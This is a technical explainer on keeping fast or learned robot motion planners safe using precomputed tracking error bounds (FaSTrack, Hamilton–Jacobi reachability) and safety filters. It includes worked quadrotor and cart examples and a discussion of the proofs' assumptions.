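# Safety margins between a fast learned planner and a slowly verified safety envelope

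## Fast planners, verified safety envelopes and the gap between them

A robot that moves among obstacles needs a planner, the component that proposes where to go next. The planner has to produce a new proposal several times a second because the robot keeps moving and encountering previously undetected obstacles. Planners reach that speed by using a much simplified model of the robot, or by being neural networks whose outputs nobody has checked in general. Proving that the robot will not hit anything takes a detailed model, a stated limit on wind and other outside influences, and usually more computing than a robot can do while it moves. Control engineers therefore often split the work. A slow computation establishes how far the real robot can stray from a plan, or which situations it can still get out of, and the fast planner operates within those limits. If the split works, safety depends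 on the slow computation, so the planner can be crude or opaque.

### A quadrotor that plans as a point

Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, simulated a quadrotor crossing a windy space full of obstacles that it could detect only within 2 metres. Its planner treated it as a point that flies along straight lines at 0.5 m/s and turns corners instantly. That makes planning easy: the program grows a tree of random line segments until a branch reaches the goal. A real quadrotor cannot fly like this. It moves sideways only by tilting, the tilt takes time to build up, and the vehicle has inertia. For one horizontal direction, with a dot for rate of change, the two descriptions are

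$$\text{point:}\quad \dot x = b$$

$$\text{quadrotor:}\quad \dot\omega = 10\,(a-\theta),\qquad \dot\theta = \omega - 8\theta,\qquad \dot v = g\tan\theta,\qquad \dot x = v + d$$

Here $x$ is position and $b$ is the velocity the planner picks (at most 0.5 m/s). In the second line, $a$ is the commanded tilt (at most 10 degrees), $\omega$ is the tilt rate, $\theta$ is the tilt angle, $v$ is velocity and $d$ is the wind disturbance (at most 0.1 m/s).

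Suppose the planned path runs straight at a wall and turns ninety degrees 20 centimetres before it. The point can make this turn. The quadrotor, in level flight at 0.5 m/s, commands its full backward tilt at the corner. Solving the equations shows that it still needs nearly 0.9 seconds and about 30 centimetres to stop, so it hits the wall. If a breeze towards the wall rises to its limit at the same moment, the stopping distance increases to almost 40 centimetres. In *FaSTrack*, a blog post on the same work, Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin compare this to a cyclist following a path that a pedestrian has traced straight towards a tree, with a sharp turn at the last second.

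### Why a guessed margin is not enough, and a better planner is not either

The traditional remedy is to add a margin by having the planner treat obstacles as somewhat larger than they are. This helps a good deal, but Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) point out in *FaSTrack*, the longer journal treatment of the method, that a margin chosen by rule of thumb guarantees nothing. An engineer who tested the corner above in still air would see an overshoot of 30 centimetres and might choose a margin of 35, but the vehicle would then crash on the first windy day. A plan with several badly timed turns can take the vehicle even further off course. For the limits given above, Herbert and colleagues computed a worst case of 0.81 metres in each direction.

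That number also applies to only one tracking controller, which makes the machine follow the plan. In the blog post's simulations, a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller, let the quadrotor drift outside the computed bound, while the controller produced by the computation kept it inside. A margin is therefore hard to interpret unless the controller is stated. Guessing high doesn't solve this, because a larger margin leaves less room between obstacles. With 0.81 metres added to every obstacle, two obstacles must be more than 1.62 metres apart for a planned path to fit between them, even before allowing for the vehicle's width.

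The other remedy is to plan with the detailed equations from the start. This was too slow for a long time, but no longer is. Gao, Lu and Kingston (2026), in *Fast Asymptotically Optimal Kinodynamic Planning via Vectorization*, timed planners on a quadrotor model with twelve state variables. One established planner took a median of 1.4 seconds to find a first route through a window. Another took 85 seconds and succeeded in only 41 of 100 attempts. Their planner, which runs thousands of trials in parallel on a graphics processor, took 175 milliseconds there and between 13 and 56 milliseconds in three other settings. Duong, Ramsey and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrafast Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning via Differential Flatness*, planned a robot arm's motion with its full dynamics in about 90 microseconds. When the same arm followed a path planned from geometry alone, it knocked over the boxes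 beside it.

Neither of these planners models wind, so each produces a route that the machine could follow if nothing disturbed it. Accounting for every disturbance that might occur at every moment is still slow. The most general technique for that, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, lays a grid over all the states the machine could be in and computes the worst outcome from each grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, used a grid of about 159 million points for a car model with five variables, and they put the practical limit at about six variables unless the equations have some special structure. Ten variables at fifty points each would take roughly $10^{17}$ points. Herbert and colleagues handled their ten-variable quadrotor by splitting the problem into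 three smaller ones, one for each axis, and still did the calculation before the flight.

### The terms, with the quadrotor as the example

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers sufficient to predict what the system will do next under given inputs. This quadrotor's state has ten numbers: three for position, three for velocity, two tilt angles and two tilt rates. The *dynamics* are the equations that give the state's rate of change. The *control limits* are the limits on what the motors can deliver, here a commanded tilt of at most 10 degrees and a vertical thrust setting between zero and 1.5 times gravity.

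A *disturbance* is an outside influence that stays within stated limits and is otherwise unknown. The wind, for example, may blow at up to 0.1 m/s along each axis, in any pattern. In the mathematics, the wind can also respond at each instant to whatever the controller does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that this is reasonable because, although real wind does not react to a controller, one of the possible winds happens to be the worst for the controls chosen.

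The *planning model* is the simplified set of equations that the planner's proposals satisfy, here those of a point with three coordinates and no wind. The *tracking model* is the detailed set, with ten variables and wind, that represents the real machine. The *tracking error bound* is a set, fixed in advance, that always contains the gap between the machine and the plan. For the quadrotor, it is a box extending 0.81 metres in each direction, and the margin comes directly from it.

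A *reachable set* can be computed forwards or backwards in time. The forward set contains every state the quadrotor could reach within, say, two seconds. The backward set, computed from the collision states, contains every state from which the wind can force a collision within two seconds, whatever the controller does. A quadrotor half a metre from a wall and closing at 3 m/s is already in the backward set, although it is touching nothing, because at a tilt of 10 degrees it would need more than two and a half metres to stop. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, make the same distinction between states that are merely collision-free and states that are safe.

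Safety for all future time requires something stronger, a *controlled invariant set*, which is a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever despite disturbances. For the quadrotor, the states in which it hovers slowly near one spot, well away from the walls, form such a set if the set leaves enough room for gusts. Small sets are easy to find, but it is hard to find one large enough to work in. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that never moves stays in a controlled invariant set but may not satisfy customers.

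Nobody has to simulate an infinite future to check invariance. Describe the set by a function $h$ that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. If $f(s,u)$ gives the rate of change of state $s$ under control $u$, then (given a smooth $h$ whose slope does not vanish at the boundary) the set is controlled invariant exactly when every boundary state has a permitted control with

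$$\nabla h(s)\cdot f(s,u) \ge 0.$$

Wherever the system reaches the edge, some available control turns it back or lets it slide along it. If the model includes wind, the control must do this against every permitted wind. A *certificate* is a function whose checked properties imply a safety claim in this way. The *safety envelope* is the set of states from which a verified controller can still keep the system safe. Its shape depends on more than position. In the car example of Wang and colleagues, the safe part of the track shrinks inwards from the edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to brake or turn.

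### Slow before the flight, or slow during it

"Slow" can refer to a computation that finishes before the machine moves. It can run for as long as its designers can wait, and it produces a table for the vehicle to use in flight. In the quadrotor simulation, a full cycle of planning and control averaged 25 milliseconds, of which getting the control from the table took about 5. The computation also needs no map of the room, since it uses only the difference between the vehicle and the plan. However, the table becomes outdated if the vehicle picks up a parcel or meets a stronger wind than the table was computed for.

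"Slow" can also refer to a check that runs during operation, but less often than the planner. Wang and colleagues report a special-purpose chip that re-solves a four-variable safety problem four times a second, so that the envelope can follow moving obstacles. A planner with a 25-millisecond cycle would issue ten proposals between two such updates, and the machine needs a safe action in the meantime. One solution is to always keep a manoeuvre in reserve that has already passed the check. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) takes this approach for cars with blocked views. The car adopts a new plan only if a safe fallback trajectory exists at the next step for every movement the other road users could make. Otherwise, it follows the fallback from the step before. The safety argument is by induction, so it requires a safe fallback at the start and reachable sets for the other road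 users that are either exact or too large.

### A margin beforehand, a filter afterwards

The slow computation can either constrain the planner before it plans or check its plan afterward. FaSTrack constrains it beforehand by enlarging the obstacles by the tracking error bound, and the planner looks for a path through the remaining free space. No later step checks the individual plan. The planner therefore has to avoid the enlarged obstacles and follow the planning model, in which the point never exceeds 0.5 m/s. A neural network may well fail to do either, but a short program can test both conditions without modeling tilt or wind, because they concern only a path of simple segments.

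A *safety filter* checks each action the planner proposes, an arrangement long known as the Simplex architecture. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that evaluates the action, a fallback controller that can keep the system in its envelope, and a rule for intervening. On the quadrotor, the planner might send a tilt command directly. The monitor checks whether the vehicle would still be inside its envelope afterward. If it would, the command passes unchanged; otherwise the fallback controller brakes, so the planner itself doesn't need to represent obstacles.

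A margin rules out narrow gaps on every flight, including calm ones in which the vehicle never strays by more than a few centimetres. A filter leaves those gaps open and intervenes when the vehicle gets into difficulty, but the motion can become jerky if the planner keeps pushing towards the boundary and control switches back and forth. The same precomputed sets can serve either purpose, so the choice does not depend on the underlying mathematics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes RTS, which reuses the reachable sets from an earlier planning method, RTD. RTS uses them to test the trajectory a learning agent picks and to substitute a safe one when the test fails.

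### What "verified" covers

In this field, "verified" describes a claim about a model under stated limits. For the quadrotor, the claim is roughly that the vehicle never leaves the box around the plan if it moves as the ten equations prescribe, the wind stays below 0.1 m/s on each axis, and the controller knows the true state. In a wind of 0.2 m/s the vehicle may still stay inside the box, but this has not been proved.

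Herbert and colleagues also require the vehicle to detect obstacles from at least twice the tracking error bound plus the longest step the planner can take. That comes to 1.62 metres plus the step, which the simulated 2-metre sensor satisfies. A sensor that misses a pane of glass fails this condition, and the proof cannot reveal the failure. A filter is no better protected, because the monitor and the fallback controller normally use the same position estimate, so an error in it affects both. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a sound target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly notes that when robots handle objects, a plan can pass formal verification while relying on stale perception or leaving out assumptions about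 contact.

According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety proof only sets out conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not occur, so critics misread such proofs when they object that they promise an absolute safety no machine can have. Engineers call the conditions a system is built for its operational design domain. The reply seems right, but somebody still has to show that the conditions hold when the system is in use. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that in open environments such as road traffic, designers cannot list every possible situation at design time.

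When the conditions hold, the design's value depends on whether the guarantee holds for any planner, including a learned one that nobody has examined, and on how much performance is lost. *Conservatism* is the speed or free space given up because the margin is larger than the machine's actual behaviour requires. Proofs address the guarantee, and computed bounds give the size of the margin for particular machines. Estimates from data replace assumed limits with measured errors, but the guarantee then usually holds only with some probability. Experiments can expose a wrong model but cannot replace a proof. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that showing an automated car to be acceptably safe by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. Aircraft and cars already in service provide the longest record, though mostly for simpler envelopes than the quadrotor's.

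## The proof that a fixed margin holds for any planner

FaSTrack, the method behind the quadrotor's 0.81-metre margin, models the vehicle as chasing an imaginary point that moves along the plan. It calculates how large the gap between them can get if the point always moves in the way that is hardest to follow. If that gap has an upper limit, the limit works as a margin for every planner, including a neural network that nobody has examined.

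### Measuring the machine from the plan

The calculation uses the machine's position relative to the plan and ignores its position in the room. Let $s$ be the state of the tracking model and $p$ the state of the planning model. The *relative state* is

$$r = \Phi\,(s - Qp).$$

The matrix $Q$ pads $p$ with zeros so that it has as many entries as $s$. For the quadrotor, it matches the three position coordinates in $p$ with those in $s$, so $r$ consists of three position gaps followed by the vehicle's own velocities, tilt angles and tilt rates. Chen and colleagues call the gaps error states and the other entries auxiliary states. Only the gaps count as tracking error here, but the auxiliary states determine what the gaps will be a moment later.

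$\Phi$ is a change of viewpoint. A plan made for a moving point needs none, so $\Phi$ leaves everything as it is. For a car that follows a plan made for a simpler car, $\Phi$ rotates the gap into the view from the planned car, so that "two metres north" might become "two metres ahead". The compass heading then drops out of the equations, and only the difference between the two headings remains. Either way the result has the form

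$$\dot r = g(r, u_s, u_p, d),$$

where $u_s$ is the machine's control, $u_p$ the planner's command and $d$ the disturbance. Nothing in this equation refers to the room, but not every pair of models allows this. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning*, call it difficult to say in general when a suitable $\Phi$ exists, and they provide a catalogue of pairs for which one does.

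### The worst case as a game

Choose an error function $l(r)$, for instance the distance between machine and plan. The *value function* $V(r,T)$ gives, for each starting state $r$, the largest error that will occur within time $T$ under the best control and the worst planning and wind:

$$V(r,T) = \sup_{\gamma_p,\,\gamma_d}\ \inf_{u_s(\cdot)}\ \max_{0\le t\le T}\ l\big(r(t)\big).$$

The innermost term gives the worst moment of a single run. The infimum then selects the control that makes this moment as mild as possible, and the supremum selects the planner strategy $\gamma_p$ and the wind strategy $\gamma_d$ that make it as severe as possible. The calculation assumes an adversarial planner, though no one expects a real path planner to try to evade its own robot.

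Like the wind described earlier, the planner may respond instantly to the machine's current control, but neither opponent may respond to its future control. Bansal and colleagues formalize this by requiring that if two control histories agree up to now, the opponent's responses to them also agree up to now. Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Planning, Fast and Slow* that letting the opponent respond at each instant adds no pessimism for their models. The order of play doesn't affect the outcome because the machine's control and the planner's command enter the equations in separate terms and the disturbance is simply added.

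The value function can be built up backwards from the end. With no time left, the worst error still to come is the present error, so $V(r,0)=l(r)$. With a short time $\delta$ more, it is either the present error or the worst that can follow after one step, whichever is larger:

$$V(r,\tau+\delta) \approx \max\Big\{\, l(r),\ \min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,\,d} V\big(r+\delta\, g(r,u_s,u_p,d),\ \tau\big) \Big\}.$$

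Here $\tau$ is the time remaining. A computer can apply this rule at every point of a grid, over and over. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the rule becomes the *Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality*:

$$\max\Big\{\, l(r)-V,\ \ -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + \min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,\,d}\nabla V\cdot g(r,u_s,u_p,d) \Big\} = 0.$$

The value at a state is never less than the present error. Where it is greater, its rate of change with the time remaining equals the rate at which the planner and wind can drive the state towards worse values despite the best control.

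If the machine is agile enough compared with the plan, the values stop changing once $\tau$ is large, and the limit $V_\infty(r)$ gives the worst error over all future time. Let $\underline V$ be its smallest value. The tracking error bound is the set of relative states that attain it,

$$\mathcal B = \{\, r : V_\infty(r)\le \underline V \,\}.$$

The planner needs only the position part of this set, so the last step drops the auxiliary states and keeps every gap that occurs in $\mathcal B$ with at least one combination of velocity, tilt and tilt rate. The obstacles are enlarged by the box that this projection produces.

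The same table supplies the tracking controller. At each relative state the best control is the one that pushes the value downhill fastest against the worst opposition:

$$u_s^*(r) = \arg\min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,\,d}\ \nabla V_\infty(r)\cdot g(r,u_s,u_p,d).$$

In flight this amounts to looking up a slope and, for most vehicle models, applying a simple formula.

The earlier *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (2016) also bounds the error independently of the route, but it starts from a guessed error radius. The method then computes the relative states from which the error can stay within that radius forever. If the guess is too small, no such states exist and the designer must try again. FaSTrack computes all the level sets at once and takes the smallest.

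### Why the gap stays inside

Suppose the machine starts at relative state $r$, everyone plays optimally, and after some time the relative state is $r'$. $V_\infty(r)$ is the largest error over the whole run. $V_\infty(r')$ is the largest error over the part of the run that begins at $r'$. Cutting off the beginning of a run cannot raise its maximum, so

$$V_\infty(r') \le V_\infty(r).$$

The value therefore never rises during the run. A machine that starts in $\mathcal B$, where the value is at most $\underline V$, stays in $\mathcal B$, and its error never exceeds $\underline V$ because the value is never below the error. If the planner or the wind departs from the worst case, the value is no higher, provided the machine keeps using $u_s^*$ where it matters. The argument also requires that the dynamics don't change over time, so that the run from $r'$ can be treated as a new run that also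 has an infinite horizon.

This argument requires solving the game, but a similar guarantee needs much less. In *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis*, Schweidel, Yin and colleagues (2022) start with any smooth function $V$ of the tracking error and any controller, with the initial errors inside the set $V\le\gamma$. They require the controller to make $V$ decrease wherever $V=\gamma$, for every permitted planner state, planner command and disturbance. The error then cannot leave the set, because $V$ changes continuously and would have to pass through $\gamma$ without decreasing, which contradicts the requirement. Such a function is a certificate in the earlier sense, and someone can check it without trusting the method used to find it.

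Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, train the certificate and the tracking controller as neural networks. They impose a stricter condition, requiring $V$ to decrease everywhere outside the set as well as on its edge. An error that starts outside the set therefore shrinks back towards it, and training can sample whole regions instead of a thin boundary. They then use a solver to search for violations, add any it finds to the training data and repeat. When the solver finds none, the guarantee holds within the region searched and up to the solver's numerical precision.

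The grid method has a similar gap, because the proof concerns the exact value function but the computer stores an approximation. Both FaSTrack papers add a small $\epsilon$ to $\underline V$ to allow for this, but neither derives how large $\epsilon$ has to be. *SCRAMPPI* (2026), a planning method that uses the same kind of grid solver, states that the solver's numbers are not exact certificates.

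### One bound for every planner

Any planner outputs a sequence of commands over time. The supremum in the definition of $V$ is taken over every such sequence that respects the command limits, including sequences that no sensible planner would produce. The bound therefore depends on the planning model and its limits, but on nothing else about the planner. Herbert, Chen and colleagues list random-tree search, model predictive control (which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion) and neural networks as planners that could be used. Retraining the network or replacing it with a person using a joystick does not affect the proof, as long as the commands stay within the same limits.

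Testing the planner cannot substitute for the worst-case assumption, because a network might produce gentle curves in ten thousand trials and then alternate between left and right when two routes look equally good. The bound covers that alternation, even if each reversal comes when the machine is least able to follow it.

Other methods bound the error around one route at a time. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) constructs a tube that contains the error at every instant for one given reference trajectory, and contrasts this with FaSTrack's bound for all of a planner's trajectories. Such a tube can exploit knowledge of the route. It suits a machine that repeats a fixed route, but a planner that revises its plan forty times a second would need a new tube each time.

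The planned path must still avoid the enlarged obstacles. The proof also does not guarantee progress, since a planner that moves the point back and forth in an empty corridor is safe even if the point never reaches its goal.

### A cart that chases a point

For most machines only a computer can find the bound, but one case works out by hand. A double integrator is a machine whose control sets its acceleration, such as a cart on a straight rail. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use it as their running example, and they plot the set derived here. Let $e$ be the cart's position minus the planned position and $v$ the cart's velocity:

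$$\dot e = v + d - b,\qquad \dot v = a.$$

The planner picks the velocity $b$, at most 0.5 m/s either way, and can change it instantly. The wind $d$ is at most 0.1 m/s. The cart's acceleration $a$ can reach $\alpha = 2$ m/s² either way. (If a disturbance also acted on the acceleration, $\alpha$ would be the cart's maximum acceleration minus that disturbance.) The planner's top speed plus the top wind speed is $w$, here 0.6 m/s.

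Suppose the point runs left at full speed while the wind pushes the cart to the right. To keep the gap from growing for ever, the cart must sooner or later reach a velocity of 0.6 m/s to the left. At that moment the point and the wind both reverse. The gap now changes at $2w = 1.2$ m/s, and the cart needs 0.6 seconds to match the new motion. Meanwhile the gap shifts by the usual braking distance,

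$$\frac{(2w)^2}{2\alpha} = \frac{2w^2}{\alpha} = 0.36\ \text{m}.$$

No controller can avoid this shift. The best it can do is to centre it, so that the gap goes from 0.18 metres on one side to 0.18 metres on the other. The half-width of the bound is therefore

$$R = \frac{w^2}{\alpha} = \frac{0.6^2}{2} = 0.18\ \text{m}.$$

The cart does this by trailing the point at a distance. When the point doubles back, it has to pass the cart before it can move away on the other side.

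With $l = |e|$, the whole value function has a closed form. Writing $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$V_\infty(e,v) = \max\left\{\frac{w^2}{\alpha},\ \ e+\frac{[v+w]_+^2}{2\alpha},\ \ -e+\frac{[w-v]_+^2}{2\alpha}\right\}.$$

The second entry is the worst gap on the right if the point moves away to the left from now on, and the third is its mirror image. The tracking error bound consists of the states where neither entry exceeds $w^2/\alpha$. On a plot of velocity against gap, the bound's edges are two parabolas that meet at two corners.

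The gap that the set allows depends on the cart's speed. A cart at rest must be within 9 centimetres of the plan. At 15 centimetres, it is still inside the 18-centimetre margin, but the gap can grow to 24 centimetres before the cart catches up. A cart moving at 0.5 m/s must trail the planned point by between 12 and 18 centimetres. Tracking the point with no gap at that speed is outside the set, because the cart overshoots by 30 centimetres if the point and the wind reverse direction. This is one reason an ordinary tracking controller, which tries to close the gap as far as it can, may break a bound that a different controller would keep.

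The formula also shows how the slope determines the controller. Where the second entry is largest, the value rises with $v$, so the best control is full acceleration to the left. The worst response of plan and wind raises the value at the rate $v+w$, and full acceleration lowers it at the same rate, so the value stays constant. Inside the set the slope is zero, so no control is better than any other in the worst case.

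Now suppose that the planner is known to hold a constant velocity and that the cart has already matched it. The point can no longer flee, and only the wind remains. The same formula with $w = 0.1$ gives

$$R = \frac{0.1^2}{2} = 0.005\ \text{m}.$$

A margin of half a centimetre is enough here, compared with 18 centimetres in the worst-case calculation. Allowing for the worst planner behaviour therefore makes the margin 36 times larger, which is (0.6/0.1)². This factor depends heavily on the wind. In a wind of 0.5 m/s, the two margins would be 50 and 12.5 centimetres, a factor of only 4, because the cart would have to counter the wind whatever the planner did. Neither extreme describes a normal flight, since a planner that avoids obstacles must change velocity at some point but hardly ever does so at the worst possible moments.

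Because $R$ grows with the square of $w$, slowing the planner is an effective way to free up space. Lowering the top speed to 0.25 m/s reduces the cart's margin from 18 to about 6 centimetres. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues build on this by switching between faster and slower planners in flight.

### The loop in flight

Before the flight starts, the software places the planning point so that the relative state lies in $\mathcal B$. At the start of each cycle, it adds newly sensed obstacles to the map and enlarges them by the position part of the bound. If the bound has an awkward shape, the software can use the smallest surrounding box instead, which is quicker to compute and gives a somewhat larger margin. It also shrinks the goal region by the same amount, so that the machine is inside the real goal once the planning point reaches the reduced one.

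The planner then proposes the next position of the point. The software works out the machine's state relative to that position and picks a controller. If the relative state is on the boundary of $\mathcal B$, the software must use the safety controller read from the table. In the interior, it may use any controller, such as one that saves fuel or gives a smoother ride. The machine applies the control for one time step, the point moves to its new position, and the cycle repeats.

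"On the boundary" has to refer to the full relative state, including velocity and tilt. Chen and colleagues' printed algorithm tests the position gap instead, and in two of their simulations the safety controller takes over once the gap reaches about a quarter of the bound. Those runs stayed within their limits, but such a rule is not proven safe, because at 0.5 m/s the cart is already outside the set even when its position gap is zero.

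The original algorithm, by Herbert, Chen and colleagues, has a similar problem. In every cycle it restarts the planning point at the machine's position and sets the relative state to zero. This reset does not change the machine's velocity, so a cart moving at 0.5 m/s at the restart could again end up 30 centimetres from the plan. The 2021 version leaves the planning point where the plan put it, as the proof requires.

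The sensor must detect obstacles far enough away for the enlarged map to be correct wherever the planning point moves next. Chen and colleagues require it to reveal every obstacle within one error bound of the planning point, plus the longest distance the point can travel in one planning step. But the sensor is on the machine, which may be a full error bound from the planning point, on the side away from an obstacle. The safe range measured from the machine must therefore count the bound twice, as in the 2017 condition already given for the quadrotor. For the cart, this range is about 37 centimetres with a planning cycle of 25 milliseconds. If replanning takes a full second, the point can travel half a metre in that time, and the required range rises to 86 centimetres. Slower planning therefore requires a longer sensor range but doesn't change the tracking error bound.

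Sometimes the values never settle. Suppose the cart has a top speed of 0.55 m/s. With the wind against it, it falls behind a point moving at 0.5 m/s by 5 centimetres every second, and no fixed margin can hold for ever. Chen and colleagues then use a bound that grows along the plan. For a horizon $T$ and a time $\tau$ into the plan, it is

$$\mathcal B(\tau) = \{\, r : V(r, T-\tau)\le \underline V \,\},$$

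with $\underline V$ now the smallest value of $V(r,T)$. The proof is the same as before, except that the remaining run is shorter than the original one, so the value at $r'$ has to be read from the table for the time that is left. Obstacles that the machine will pass soon get a small enlargement and later ones a larger one. If plan and wind have been kinder than the worst case, the software can look for the earliest $\tau$ whose set still contains the present relative state, and continue from there with the smaller bound.

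The drawbacks are that the guarantee ends at the horizon, the computer must store a table for every time step, and the sensor range has to allow for the largest bound. According to Chen and colleagues, it is an open question how to tell in advance whether the values will settle for a given pair of models. In practice a designer can usually make them settle by choosing a slower planning model.

### What the proof takes for granted

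Most of the assumptions can be quantified for the cart. Each row of the table changes one of them and gives the margin the cart would then need instead of the computed 18 centimetres.

| Actual conditions | Half-width needed |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.18 m |
| Acceleration 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 | 0.24 m |
| Wind 0.2 m/s instead of 0.1 | 0.245 m |
| Planner commands 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 | 0.405 m |
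| Cart responds 0.1 s late | 0.24 m |

The margin is guaranteed only if the tracking model is correct. A load that makes the cart a third heavier cuts its maximum acceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², and the 18-centimetre margin is then 6 centimetres too short. Chen and colleagues state that they assume a perfectly representative model, and they leave updating the value function during operation to future work. A designer can instead compute the margin with a pessimistic acceleration limit, but this makes it wider on every run. An effect missing from the equations altogether, such as a flexing frame, is harder to deal with because the model contains no limit for it that a designer could set pessimistically.

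The guarantee requires disturbances to stay within their stated limits. A steady wind above the limit makes the bound too small, as in the table. A single hard shove instead throws the relative state out of $\mathcal B$ and onto a larger level set. From there FaSTrack guarantees only that the value will not rise further, not that the state will return to $\mathcal B$. In *Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions*, Gong, Li and Herbert (2024) simulated a quadrotor that received sudden displacements near obstacles, and it collided in 85% of 40 runs. They had placed these shocks where a crash was likely, so the 85% rate shows how badly the guarantee can fail but is a poor estimate of how often it would. With randomly drawn shocks, the collision rate was below 10%.

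The repair by Gong and colleagues weights later errors more and more heavily in the value function, and the resulting controller brings the machine back to the bound at a chosen exponential rate. Because the planning point isn't a physical object, the software can also move it after a shove to where the machine can return without hitting anything. Gong and colleagues recorded no collisions with this method, though flights with position shocks averaged 115 seconds instead of 102. The repair still fails if the shove leaves the machine in a state where no control could prevent a crash.

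The proof requires perfect sensing of both the obstacles and the machine's own state. If the cart's position estimate is always 3 centimetres off in the same direction, the whole set shifts by 3 centimetres, and a margin of 21 centimetres is enough. A fluctuating error acts on the controller like repeated small disturbances, and enlarging the obstacles by a fixed amount no longer guarantees safety.

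The planner's commands must stay within their limits. This condition matters most for a learned planner and is the easiest to enforce. A few lines of code can cap the speed at 0.5 m/s by moving the planning point more slowly along the same path. The code must also check that every new plan starts from the current planning point. If a network replans from anywhere else, such as the cart's measured position, the gap jumps. The proof allows the point to change velocity instantly, but not position.

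Other formulations restrict the velocity too. Schweidel and colleagues define the error as the difference in both position and velocity, so each new velocity command makes the error jump. Their framework accepts any planning algorithm that limits the planner's state, commands and the change from one command to the next.

The proof assumes continuous control, but a computer issues commands at intervals. The quadrotor in the 2017 simulation received a new command every 100 milliseconds. At that interval, if the point and wind reverse just after the cart's controller acts, the gap can change by another 12 centimetres before the next command, which adds about 6 centimetres to the margin on each side. An interval of 10 milliseconds adds 6 millimetres. Both FaSTrack papers refer to separate methods for sampled control and don't address the issue themselves.

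*Optimization Based Planner Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees* (2019) notes that its planner enforces the constraints only at sampled instants, and assumes they are close enough together. At 0.5 m/s with a check every 0.2 seconds, the point moves 10 centimetres between checks and could cut the corner of an enlarged obstacle.

Finally, the planning point needs room to stop. When a new obstacle comes into view and no new plan is ready, the point can stay where it is if the planning model allows an instant stop. A speed of zero is within the command limits, so the error bound still holds, and the machine settles around a point that is clear of every enlarged obstacle. If a learned planner's proposal fails the obstacle check, the software discards it and holds the point still in the same way. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use this in their safety proof, where the point stops or reverses only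 if replanning finds nothing better.

A planning model that cannot stop loses this protection. In the car example of Chen and colleagues, the planned car moves at a constant speed and can only steer. The real car still stays within its bound of the plan, but the plan may reach a dead end. Ruling that out requires a further argument that some safe continuation always exists. Even a planned point that can stop is safe only among stationary obstacles, because a pedestrian can walk into the space around it.

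## Proofs that assume more about the plan and need less margin

The cart's 18-centimetre margin allows for a planner that reverses direction at the worst possible moment, as often as its limits permit. A proof that covers fewer plans can usually use a smaller margin. *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2018) describes a choice between bounding the error for "too many" trajectories and for "too few". Its example of too many is FaSTrack. A robot with a short list of verified manoeuvres has too few if none of them fits the room. Several methods fall between the two and need less margin, but they restrict what the planner may propose or add computation while the machine is moving.

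### Every command, with a margin that depends on its size

The broadest guarantees cover every command the planner could issue. Girard and Pappas set out a general theory of these guarantees in 2009, called *approximate simulation*. "Simulation" here means that a detailed system imitates a simplified one, called its abstraction, which in this setting is the planning model.

A *simulation function* $V(s,p)$ compares the tracking model's state $s$ with the planning model's state $p$, and it is never smaller than the distance between their positions. It comes with an *interface*, a rule that converts the planner's command $u_p$ into a control for the machine. Under that rule, $V$ must fall whenever it is large compared with the command:

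$$V(s,p) > \gamma(|u_p|)\ \Rightarrow\ \dot V < 0.$$

Here $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. The gap between machine and plan then never exceeds the larger of the initial value of $V$ and $\gamma(u_{\max})$, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest command. The argument is the same as the earlier one for certificates, except that $\gamma$ gives a margin for every command limit. A designer who lowers the planner's top speed can therefore get the new margin from $\gamma$ without repeating the computation.

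For the cart, a simple interface is $a = -k^2 e - 2kv$ with $k = 5.4$ per second, where $e$ is again the position gap and $v$ the cart's velocity. Suppose the cart starts at rest on the planned point in still air, and the point then moves at up to 0.5 m/s in any pattern. Solving the linear equations for the worst pattern gives a gap of 18.5 centimetres, and the cart's acceleration stays within its 2 m/s² limit. The best possible controller would keep the gap to 12.5 centimetres, so the simple one needs more margin, but it is easy to analyse. With the same interface, halving the planner's top speed halves the gap.

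Recent work extends the idea to systems that are harder to analyse. Li and colleagues use a condition with a single fixed level in place of $\gamma$. They train neural networks to meet this condition, so the equations of motion need not be polynomials. An untrained network produces poor controls, so the training also rewards the network for imitating a model predictive controller that uses linearised error equations. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Niu and colleagues that also uses simulation functions to bound tracking errors, and a 2025 formulation by Siriya and colleagues whose error equations have the same form as theirs.

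Li and colleagues apply the margin to every limit on the machine's state, not only to obstacles. If the machine must stay below 2 m/s and its velocity can differ from the plan's by up to 0.3 m/s, the plan must stay below 1.7 m/s.

### Every plan that the machine could follow in still air

Much of the margin that works for any planner is there because a plan may contain corners that the machine cannot turn. A planner that uses the tracking model with only the disturbance left out produces no such corners. *Tube model predictive control* uses this idea, and Mayne and colleagues published a well-known version in 2005. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, note that such methods generally work only for linear systems.

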